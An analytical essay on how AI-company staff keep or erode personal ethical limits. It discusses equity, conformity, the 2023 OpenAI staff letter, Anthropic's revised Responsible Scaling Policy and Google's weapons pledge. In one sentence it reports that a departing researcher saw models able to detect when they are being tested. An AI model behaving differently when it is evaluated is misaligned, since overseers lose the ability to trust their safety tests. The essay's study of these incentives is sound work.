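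Later evidence is more mixed. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers with reputations to protect advised clients on how much money was in jars of coins. Deck and Tracy concluded that compulsory disclosure can make bias worse, but that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory results conflict, and that feedback, penalties and social norms reduced the harm in some experiments. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

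Bias at an AI developer is rarely that obvious. A researcher might begin a launch meeting by saying, "I hold shares in the company, so bear that in mind," and then argue for release more forcefully than they would have without the warning. Colleagues who hold the same shares may not discount the argument at all. The warning is still worth giving, but it doesn't make the argument less biased.

### Who might feel licensed at an AI developer

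No published study appears to have tested moral licensing among AI staff. Experiments on the effect have mostly involved students or online volunteers making small or hypothetical decisions minutes after a minor good deed.

If being watched matters, an office may encourage licensing more than an anonymous online survey does. Colleagues who see a safety researcher approve a shortened test also remember the release that the researcher delayed, so they may grant the license themselves by asking fewer questions. In one experiment that Ferguson and colleagues describe, people were more forgiving of an ambiguous act when the person had a good record, but they condemned a blatant act that contradicted the record. A researcher known for caution could probably shorten a test without much criticism, but would probably be criticized for hiding a failed one.

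People who have worked together for years know far more about each other than an experimenter knows about a student. Rotella and colleagues expect licensing to excuse only slightly worse behavior, since anything worse would damage the person's reputation. Licensing is therefore a better explanation for a missing caveat in a report than for silence about a serious danger.

For someone who has pledged most of their wealth to charity, moral credit could still excuse a doubtful decision about a model, even though the good deed was in a different area. Moral credentials should not, because giving money away is little evidence of how well a person judges test results. The data don't settle which explanation is right. Ferguson and colleagues found slight licensing between unrelated acts and none between related ones, whereas Rotella and colleagues found no difference between the two.

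An employee who thinks "we're the responsible company" relies mostly on other people's good deeds. Donnelly and colleagues mention an older study in which a close friend's unprejudiced hiring choice was enough to produce licensing. Whether an employer's reputation has a similar effect on AI staff is unknown. The employee can also act consistently with the thought, by taking it to mean that a responsible company should test for the full six weeks.

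### Telling a license from an honest judgement

A person can honestly conclude that their good work outweighs the harm of one decision. The difficulty is that someone who feels licensed may say exactly the same thing. One way to separate the two is to ask which good deeds depend on the decision. Let P be the good a researcher has already done and H the harm from approving a rushed release. Let A be the good they can do in future if they approve it, and R the good they can do if they refuse. Approving is better than refusing only if

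(P + A − H) − (P + R) = A − R − H > 0

P cancels out because the past work exists either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher's safeguards have already prevented 10 units of harm. Approving the release would do 3 units of harm but preserve influence worth 1 unit. The researcher's total would still be positive at 8 units, but refusing would leave it at 10. To argue honestly for approving, the researcher would have to show that the influence is worth more than 3 units, and past achievements don't show that.

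Past work can still be relevant as evidence of what someone will do next, since a researcher who has delayed three releases is more likely to delay a fourth. To check whether they are using that record to excuse a decision, the researcher can ask whether they would accept it from a new colleague with the same prospects of doing good but no achievements yet.

Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that people who expected to do something that might look racist first tried to show that they weren't racist. If staff tended to take on visible safety tasks shortly before approving doubtful releases, that would look more like licensing than honest weighing. But the pattern could also arise because safety work naturally increases before a launch.

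An experiment could give a clearer answer. A company could have half the participating staff write about their own safety work and the other half about their commute, then ask everyone to judge an invented proposal for a rushed release. If staff judged the proposal on its merits, both groups should approve it equally often. Licensing would lead the safety group to approve it more often, especially if they knew a colleague would read their answers, while a desire to be consistent with their past work would lead them to approve it less often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardized effect size of 0.5, the company would need about 130 people, and for 0.2 it would need nearly 800.

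## Pay, colleagues and what staff come to believe

Most personal limits depend on how dangerous a person believes AI is and how much they trust their employer. If those beliefs change, a limit can lose its force even if the person never excuses a breach of it. An employee who once thought a rushed release could kill thousands of people, but now thinks it would cause a few embarrassing headlines, has little reason to resign over it. Pay, colleagues and learning more about the work can all change these beliefs.

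### What staff own and when they can sell it

AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, a share in the ownership of the company. Employees usually earn it in stages, a process called vesting, and anyone who leaves forfeits whatever has not yet vested. Staff of a private company can't sell even their vested shares until the company goes public or makes a tender offer, in which it arranges for investors to buy shares from staff.

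Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people. According to TechSpot, that is seven times what Google paid in 2003, adjusted for inflation. A few very large packages may raise the average, so a typical employee may receive much less. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation.

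Anthropic's new employees have to stay six months before any equity vests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned over AI safety after four months. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years before leaving, and Axios presumed their stock had vested.

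Leaving a company doesn't always end a person's financial interest in it. Roytburg (2026) interviewed Andrew Ho for *‘I’m just stuck’*. Ho left OpenAI after eight months with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until some time after the company went public. He called the shares a "huge proportion of my net worth", yet said publicly that AI companies were overvalued. So people don't always believe, or say, what would make them richer. Ho suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't think much about such questions.

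A tripwire can give someone a financial interest in reaching a particular judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has $3 million in vested shares and $2 million still to vest. Objecting to a launch would make a delay 5 percentage points more likely, and a delay would cut the share price by 2%. The expected cost of objecting is then $5,000 (5,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05), while resigning would forfeit the $2 million in unvested shares. A researcher who has promised to resign over an unsafe release therefore stands to lose $2 million by concluding that a release is unsafe, compared with an expected $5,000 if the promise were only to object.

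### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI also risked losing shares that had already vested. In its exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told departing staff that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep those shares. Those who signed received nothing else in return, and promised never to disparage the company and to keep the terms secret. If they broke the agreement, OpenAI could recover the shares and its legal costs. The company gave some departing staff only seven days to decide, and told one who refused to sign that he could be excluded from future share sales.

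The term "general release" did appear in the paperwork that staff signed on joining, but people normally understand it as a waiver of legal claims. Former employees who had seen the full terms could not discuss them. So someone whose limit was "I will resign and explain why in public" would probably have learned the consequences of doing that only when they left.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign because he wanted to stay free to criticize the company. His vested equity was worth about US$1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to NZ Herald. He had written that he worried the company was "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions".

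Vox reported the terms that May. Altman apologized, saying he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then obtained documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company power to do so. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes how, within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause for future leavers and released most former staff from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

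The agreements restricted only what people said, but they may have influenced the beliefs of those who stayed, who would have heard fewer criticisms from former colleagues.

### How taking a side changes a judgement

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether people's interests affect what they sincerely consider fair. They gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they bargained over a settlement for real money. If they failed to agree, both paid legal costs, and a judge who had read the same file set the amount.

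Before bargaining, each student privately predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy. In the first study, students playing the motorcyclist predicted about $14,500 more than those playing the driver, and the settlement they considered fair was about $17,700 higher. The bonus makes it unlikely that they were just posturing.

The researchers then varied when the students learned which side they were on. In later experiments, they tried to correct the bias.

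| What the students did | Gap between the two sides' predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned their side before reading the file | $18,555 | 28% |
| Learned their side after reading the file | $6,936 | 6% |
| Bargained without help, in a later experiment | $21,783 | 35% |
| First listed the weaknesses in their own case | $4,674 | 4% |

Warning students about the bias did not help. Some read an explanation of it and took a short test to show they understood, but the gap was no smaller and they settled no more often. They expected their opponents to be biased but did not correct their own predictions. Writing an essay in favor of the other side didn't help either.

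These students had held their positions for less than an hour and had a few dollars at stake, whereas an AI researcher may have held theirs for years and have millions of dollars at stake. But the researcher isn't bargaining against anyone, and some companies pay safety staff to look for problems. The group also found a similar bias outside the laboratory when it asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to name comparable districts. The unions named districts with higher salaries than those the boards named.

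The timing result suggests that people read evidence differently once they have a side. Before accepting a job at an AI developer, someone could therefore write down how they would judge several specific cases. Later, before deciding that a line has not been crossed, they could list the best reasons to think it has. Promising to "watch out for bias" would probably do little.

### Agreeing with colleagues

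Colleagues can influence an employee who owns no shares. In a 2023 replication of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader tested how often people go along with a group. Each of 210 participants had to say which of several lines matched another in length, while sitting with five people who secretly worked for the researchers. When the five all gave the same wrong answer, participants repeated it 33% of the time. Paying for correct answers reduced this to 25%. Participants also followed the group on political statements 38% of the time.

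The political result is more relevant to AI staff, because nobody can settle a disagreement about catastrophic risk by measurement. But participants answered aloud in front of strangers, and some probably kept their own opinion. The experiment can't show whether someone who voices agreement with a team every day for three years comes to believe it.

Organizational identification is the feeling that an organization is part of who one is, so that criticism of it feels like a personal insult. In two field studies published in 2010, Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell surveyed employees about unethical acts that would benefit their employer, such as misrepresenting the truth to make the company look good. Employees who identified strongly with their organization were more willing to do such things, but only if they also believed strongly in repaying good treatment. Because these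 were surveys, they can't establish that identification caused the willingness.

Many employees of AI developers could fit this description. Someone who joined to protect the world from AI, and who has interesting work, close friends and a great deal of money because of the job, may feel they owe the company loyalty. They may also find it hard to distinguish harm to the company from harm to the mission.

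### The staff letter at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 90% of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned less than a week after he was fired.

Staff may have acted out of loyalty to Altman and one another, or to protect their money. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and many could have made millions. A collapse of the company would have prevented the sale.

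Staff could also have had good reasons to sign. The board never gave them a detailed explanation, so they had little evidence that Altman had done anything wrong, but plenty of evidence that the company was collapsing. An employee who cared only about safety might have preferred an intact OpenAI to the same researchers working at Microsoft without a nonprofit board overseeing them. Conformity could explain some of the later signatures, since anyone who held out after hundreds of colleagues had signed would have stood out.

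None of these readings neatly fits Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. He reportedly played a key role in removing Altman while holding a vested stake worth US$4 billion (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*). The money evidently did not stop him from acting, but three days later he said he regretted his part in the board's actions and signed the letter himself.

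The order in which people signed could help distinguish between the explanations. If money mattered most, employees with many shares to sell should have signed sooner than recent hires with none. If conformity mattered most, people should have signed soon after their closest teammates. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

Staff who made the threat also risked unusually little. Hemmadi reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and any other interested staff. An employee who resigns alone over a safety limit normally has no such offer and doesn't know whether anyone will follow.

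### Should safety staff refuse equity?

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of someone trying to guard against these pressures before starting a job. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk for years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He saw at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and he thought Anthropic itself could play an important role in such a disaster.

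Carlsmith had published his main views on AI before joining Anthropic, so he and others can compare them with what he says later. He planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with the company and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see its shares lose value. Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI in his own name and would need approval only for writing about his work there. If he could no longer write as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

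A reader named Adam asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Adam argued that someone who evaluates Claude should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe to train or deploy it further. Adam later added that the danger will rarely be obvious, and that even honorable people tend to rationalize when the evidence is ambiguous. The lawsuit experiments support this last point, because students with a side to defend read the same file differently.

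Drake Thomas, who works on training Anthropic's models, replied that his equity hardly affected his decisions. He could not recall thinking about it when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. He thought social and professional surroundings distorted people's views far more, and guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times the effect. When another reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, Thomas agreed that this was a risk. He said that his friends, his secure high-status job and the pleasure of being an insider, among other things, probably did bias him.

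Thomas may be right that colleagues matter more than equity, but this is a weak argument for accepting equity, since both can bias a person. One commenter concluded that safety staff should refuse equity and also have a plan for resisting their friends' opinions. Equity is at least easy to give up, while having colleagues is part of working at a company.

Promising the money to charity reduces the personal interest but doesn't remove the bias. Thomas has made a legally binding pledge to give away half his equity, and says Anthropic matches such gifts three to one for relatively early employees. If one of them pledged $1 million in shares, charities would receive $4 million with the match. If the share price fell by a quarter before the gift, charities would receive only $3 million, so a generous employee could feel the loss more than a selfish one. Thomas acknowledges that pledged money is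 still a source of bias. He adds that his own pledge changes little, because other employees plan to give far larger sums to similar causes.

Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would do much to solve it. He decided to take the equity for now and keep the option of giving it up later. He wanted the money partly for donations and partly for security, independence and his family. He also worried that if it became the norm for only safety staff to turn down equity, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable, and fewer good researchers might choose safety work.

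Refusing equity might make an employee less persuasive inside the company. One commenter imagined telling colleagues that they should accept a delay even though it would lower the value of everyone's shares, including the speaker's own. But outsiders would probably trust someone with no shares more.

Carlsmith wrote that he did not want to commit to "learning nothing that moves my worldview closer" to that of Anthropic's other staff, because he had no strong reason yet to distrust his future conclusions. Such a commitment would prevent him from changing his views for good reasons as well as from letting them erode. Without it, only his later self can judge whether a change was considered revision or erosion.

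### When insiders know more

Insiders have evidence that outsiders lack. They can test models that the public has never seen, read full incident reports and ask the people who made a decision why they made it. Someone who feared that a company ignored its safety team might join and find that the team often delays launches. Years of such evidence would probably change some people's minds.

Some insiders' views also change in ways that don't suit their employer. David Robinson joined OpenAI skeptical of catastrophic risk and left taking it seriously. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he left partly because of the pressure to compete that he saw, and because he saw models that can detect when someone is testing them.

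Even if most employees become less worried, this doesn't prove that they are biased. Suppose a recruit thinks there is a 20% chance that their employer is doing net harm. They expect that two years inside will either reassure them, lowering the figure to 10%, or alarm them, raising it to 40%. If they expect to learn without bias, the average of their possible future beliefs must equal their present belief:

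0.20 = p × 0.10 + (1 − p) × 0.40

The solution is p = 2/3, so the recruit should expect a two-in-three chance of becoming less worried and a one-in-three chance of becoming much more worried. Of 300 such recruits, about 200 would be reassured and 100 alarmed. If the alarmed ones then left, everyone who stayed would report having become less worried, even though nobody had reasoned badly. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half the staff working on long-term risks had left by August 2024.

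Recruits can use the same equation to check themselves. A recruit who is nearly certain that they will become much less worried either already has reason to be less worried or expects something other than evidence to sway them.

Privileged information can also make people worse at learning from others. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger about this shortly before Kissinger entered the White House. Ellsberg said that people with access to secrets start to regard everyone else as fools. He said they eventually discover that the secret information is often wrong, but by then they have stopped listening to anyone without a clearance. An AI researcher who dismisses outside critics because "they haven't seen what we've seen" could make the same mistake, even if the statement is true.

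Forecasts could show whether insiders' changed beliefs reflect better knowledge. Staff and informed outsiders could privately predict, for example, how many serious safety incidents a company will have over the next year, or whether it will meet a published testing deadline. If insiders have learned more, their predictions should be more accurate than outsiders', including when the accurate answer would embarrass their employer. If they are better at predicting new capabilities but consistently too optimistic about incidents, their knowledge of the technology would be no reason to trust their growing confidence in the company.

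## Whether the line was crossed: disputes over wording

An employee whose beliefs about AI haven't changed can still lose a personal limit by reading its wording more narrowly. A term such as "serious" or "violation" comes to cover less than it did when the employee wrote the limit down. When something happens that the limit would originally have covered, the employee notices, and would act if it crossed the line, but decides that it doesn't.

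### How vague words help

*Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) reported two studies of how people judge when they want to take something into account but know they shouldn't. The improper consideration had more influence when the proper ones were ambiguous. The results also suggested that people were justifying the judgement to themselves.

Suppose an employee resolves to object if the company "seriously" shortens outside testing. A reader could honestly put the threshold for "seriously" anywhere from one week to three. If the company cuts two weeks, an employee who dreads the quarrel can choose three weeks as the threshold and feel that they have applied the limit fairly. If they had written "by more than ten days", the cut would clearly have crossed the limit.

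Hsee later helped run four experiments on what people tell others about uncertain figures that only they know. How far people stretched the truth depended on how vague the information was, even when what they stood to gain or lose by misreporting stayed the same.

Puntiroli, Kandul and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the Fog*, measured a similar effect with 585 people in the United Kingdom. Each person secretly picked one of five beads in a ring. A computer then chose a target bead, and the person reported how many steps separated the two, earning more for a shorter distance. Nobody could check individual answers, but honest ones would average 2 steps. Reports averaged 1.66 when the target was obvious and 1.02 when it sat among similar-looking beads, so people understated the distance by nearly three times as much in the second case.

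The researchers counted both deliberate lies and self-serving mistakes as dishonesty, which makes the result more relevant to people who sincerely misread their own limits. People who correctly identified the hidden target misreported less, and in three further studies, so did people who had practiced finding it. However, the puzzle had a right answer, whereas an employee can study a company's safety policy, learn what it requires, and still not know how bad a breach has to be to count as "severe".

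### The lines one employee published

In 2025 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, published some of the conditions that would make him quit. He had written them down before joining or when a topic such as the RSP came up later. He divided them into "hard" and "soft" lines, and said that he wouldn't count his pay or pledged donations as a reason to avoid leaving or speaking out. He was not comfortable giving a full or exact list, but his sample included four conditions:

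- He thought that Anthropic was, on net, bad for the world.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust disappeared without a good replacement. The trust is a body with the legal power to appoint most of Anthropic's board.
- Anthropic committed a "severe or willful violation" of the RSP, or misled the public about it.
- He lost trust in the integrity of the company's leaders.

One reader asked whether "severe or willful" also applied to misleading the public. If it didn't, even a minor, careless misstatement would cross the line.

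The same reader thought that the trust had strong formal powers but used them very little. Hatfield-Dodds disagreed, pointing out that the trust received safety reports before releases and that Anthropic consulted it on changes to the RSP. But even if the reader was right, the published line mentioned only abolition, so it would not have been crossed if the trust kept its powers and never used them.

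### What version 3 changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The first version had already committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI.

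Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to delay its most capable models in some circumstances that depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises in version 3.0 |
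|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
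| Competitors press ahead with weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

In the last case, Anthropic has to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, a new kind of document that it publishes every three to six months. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the board and the trust must both approve.

Anthropic cited a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but wanted to prepare for it.

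Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, gave a fuller account in a personal post, writing that the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next major danger thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require security against state-backed attackers at that point, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. He thought a company that paused alone would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

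Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* soften the change slightly. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. But if the company chose not to pause in such a case, an employee might be unable to point to any rule it had broken.

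### Was it a violation?

After version 3 of the RSP appeared, a critic asked Hatfield-Dodds why it didn't cross his line. The critic doubted that following the amendment procedure made much difference if Anthropic was always going to change the policy once it became too burdensome. If this change didn't count, the critic couldn't see what would, short of Hatfield-Dodds deciding that Anthropic was bad for the world. If only that counted, the line about the RSP would add nothing to his other lines.

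Hatfield-Dodds replied that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions" and gave five examples of what would count as a serious or willful violation. The table lists them beside the rules in version 3.0, with an assessment of how easily people could tell that one had occurred.

| Act | Rule in version 3.0 | Could people tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead because competitors pose similar risks, without approval from the board and the trust | Both must approve if this argument plays a "major role" | Approval leaves a record, but people could dispute how large a role the argument played |
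| Breaking the promises that apply when Anthropic is in the lead | The company must have "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up | Anthropic itself judges whether it is that far ahead |
| Knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report | Reports should be "direct, candid, and informative" | Only with evidence of what the writers knew |
| Hiding too much of a report from outside reviewers | Anthropic may remove only what legal restrictions or its legal rights require | Reviewers assess the removals and can criticize them publicly |
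| Retaliating against someone who reports a breach | Anthropic must protect that person | The person would probably suspect it, but the company could give another reason |

The list meets the critic's request, because someone could recognize each act on it without first deciding that Anthropic does more harm than good. But it doesn't cover the removal of a rule. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the trust. They could remove any rule in the table this way, and breaking it would then no longer be a violation.

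A smaller change affected who would receive Anthropic's complete Risk Reports. In version 3.0, the company promised them to all staff with regular security clearance. By version 3.4, it promised them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest of the regular-clearance staff. Giving only 200 people the complete report would have broken the rule in February but complied with it in July.

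Hatfield-Dodds accepted that a bad amendment could make him leave, since it might well cross one of his other lines by convincing him that Anthropic was bad for the world or by destroying his trust in its leaders. But he considered version 3 a better response to the situation than the earlier versions. He objected to version 2 because he thought following it wouldn't lead to good outcomes, whatever sacrifices were made. He noted that governments had mostly done less about catastrophic risk than he had hoped in 2023 and 2024, and that several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments.

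### How well each side's argument holds up

The distinction between updating and violating a policy is sound. Without it, any change to a rule would count as a breach, even one that corrected a mistake or made the rule stricter. Hatfield-Dodds had also written "violation" instead of "weakening", and most people wouldn't say that an organization violates a policy by amending it through the proper procedure.

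The critic's best argument is that the line was meant to hold when a pause would be expensive, because that is when a promise to pause matters most. If the company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, an employee who relied on it has no protection. Karnofsky's account supports this worry, since he expected that the old policy might soon require a very costly pause.

His account also contains the best argument for the change. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because admitting that they had them carried such severe consequences under the old policy. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements. Still, Hsee's work predicts trouble when the criterion is vague and one answer is strongly preferred, as it was here. Two weeks before version 3, Anthropic said that its latest model did not cross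 one threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Removing an automatic pause could make such assessments more honest, but it also means that an honest assessment of serious danger might not lead to a pause.

Hatfield-Dodds's line also covered misleading the public, and his position is weaker on this point. Another critic argued that most people took the RSP to mean "we won't do this", not "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first". If so, the critic said, Anthropic had misled the public by not correcting that impression. A third critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company to the mast, like Odysseus resisting the Sirens.

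Karnofsky conceded that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he said the policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He had also seen few specific accounts of who had promised what. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic described its old commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Both descriptions can be true if the commitment was unconditional while it lasted and the company had reserved the right to withdraw it.

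Whether this crossed the line depends on what "misleading" means. The public evidence doesn't establish deliberate deception, but Karnofsky's concession comes close to establishing misleading conduct if the term includes letting a convenient misunderstanding continue. Nobody seems to have measured how many people misunderstood the policy, and the critic who raised the point admitted that good data would be hard to get.

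In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had worked with Karnofsky to develop the idea of policies like Anthropic's, suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue despite the danger if competitors posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic instead amended its policy in advance, and so avoided ever having to make that announcement.

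Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until the company needed such a clause. He thought this would leave staff with two conflicting plans and teach other developers that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. He also expected the announcement to cause little public alarm. But an employee with a tripwire would have found it very hard to explain away a statement from the company that its work was no longer safe.

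### Erosion or considered revision?

Hatfield-Dodds's judgement was a considered revision if he relied on reasons he would have accepted when he wrote the line. There is some evidence that he did. METR had published the argument about reckless competitors in 2023, so nobody invented it to excuse version 3. He also pointed to facts outside the company, such as the lack of government action.

Other evidence fits erosion. Karnofsky works at the company whose conduct he was judging. His promise not to count his pay is useful, but a person can leave money out of their reasoning and still be influenced by it. In the lawsuit experiments, students who had just learned about self-serving bias were as biased as the rest. Karnofsky also said that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news, so they explain the timing of the policy change less well.

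None of this shows that Hatfield-Dodds reasoned badly. An employee who had honestly changed his mind and one who had stretched the word "violation" could both sincerely give the same arguments. His critics could stretch the word too. The one who called version 3 a "spiritual violation" already believed that Anthropic's leaders had shown poor integrity, and so had a reason to prefer a broad reading.

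Hatfield-Dodds has published no dated note showing what he meant by "violation" when he wrote the line. If he had written in one that "they may drop the promise to pause if competitors don't follow", that would strongly suggest that he applied the line as he had intended. If he had written that "the promise to pause is the whole point", that would suggest that the line's meaning had changed, though he could still have had good reasons for changing his mind.

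### What a clause on amendments would have settled

Other companies revise their published promises too, as Google did with its AI principles. A sentence about amendments, written in advance, could have settled whether version 3 crossed the line. Each of these invented clauses gives a different answer:

- "A violation means breaking the version in force." Version 3 would not have crossed the line. Readers could have pointed out the weakness in 2025, before anyone had to defend a particular amendment.
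- "Removing the promise to pause counts as a violation, whatever the reason." Version 3 would have crossed the line on the day it took effect. Hatfield-Dodds would then have had to resign over a policy he considered safer, or openly break his commitment.
- "Removing the promise counts unless two leading competitors have refused to make the same one." The answer would have depended on the competitors' conduct, which outsiders could check.

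These clauses would have separated the question of whether Hatfield-Dodds had kept his word from whether version 3 makes a catastrophe less likely, but they would not have answered the second.

A clause about removing promises could also fail to cover changes to what a promise means. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft that it put into effect the same month. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that the standard had to stop. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had believed the company aimed to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing a model, while others had understood the goal to be more modest. An employee who had resolved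 to quit if Anthropic released a powerful model without "ASL-3 security" would have seen the same name in the policy before and after the change.

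## What staff do after a line is crossed

An employee who has decided that a breach crosses their limit still has to act. They can object inside the company, refuse the task, report the matter to a board or regulator, speak publicly, or resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes them put off leaving, and Hirschman thought it often made them more willing to speak up while they stayed.

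In Hirschman's terms, resigning is exit, while objecting, reporting and speaking publicly are forms of voice. Someone who refuses a task does a little of both, staying at the company but withdrawing from part of its work. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to people they might lose. But exit can also weaken voice, an idea Hirschman developed after seeing Nigeria's state railway perform badly despite competition from trucks. The customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, so the railway was under less pressure to improve.

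### What holds people back

One obstacle to acting is doubt that it will make any difference. Alex Turner, the research scientist who campaigned against Google's government contracts, guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He may have been right, but if all 100 stay because they share his guess, no one will find out whether it is correct.

Employees may also think the company would replace them if they resigned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's work brings a dangerous model forward by ten days, and a replacement's would bring it forward by nine. Resigning then delays the model by only one day. The same reasoning applies to good work. If a safety researcher catches ten problems a year and a replacement would catch nine, staying catches only one more. So people who believe anyone could do their job can't also claim the company would lose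 a vital safeguard without them, unless they expect the replacement to be as skilled but less careful.

People also feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Something similar may have happened to the contract proposal that Turner sent to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls that one of the senior policy staff responsible for evaluating it referred him to their own staff, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. As far as he knows, nobody ever rejected the proposal. He accepts that there may have been a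 legitimate reason for the delay.

Staff may also be afraid to resign or object. Someone who resigns may lose a work visa as well as money and friends, and an employer may punish someone who objects and stays. Turner says he was scared at times during his campaign, and he had no new job when he published his account of it.

### The weapons pledge and Google's principles

Google is an unusually good case for studying what people do after a line is crossed, because several of its leaders made a specific public promise years before it was tested. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, announced a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use. Google DeepMind signed as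 an organization. Its co-founders Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman also signed, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. Adams, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, also named Google's Jeff Dean as a signatory.

That year Google also published AI principles that ruled out some applications, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it removed both prohibitions. The new version instead promised "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by saying that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. Google's *Responsible AI* presents such changes as routine,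 saying that the company consistently reviews its policies and updates them when necessary.

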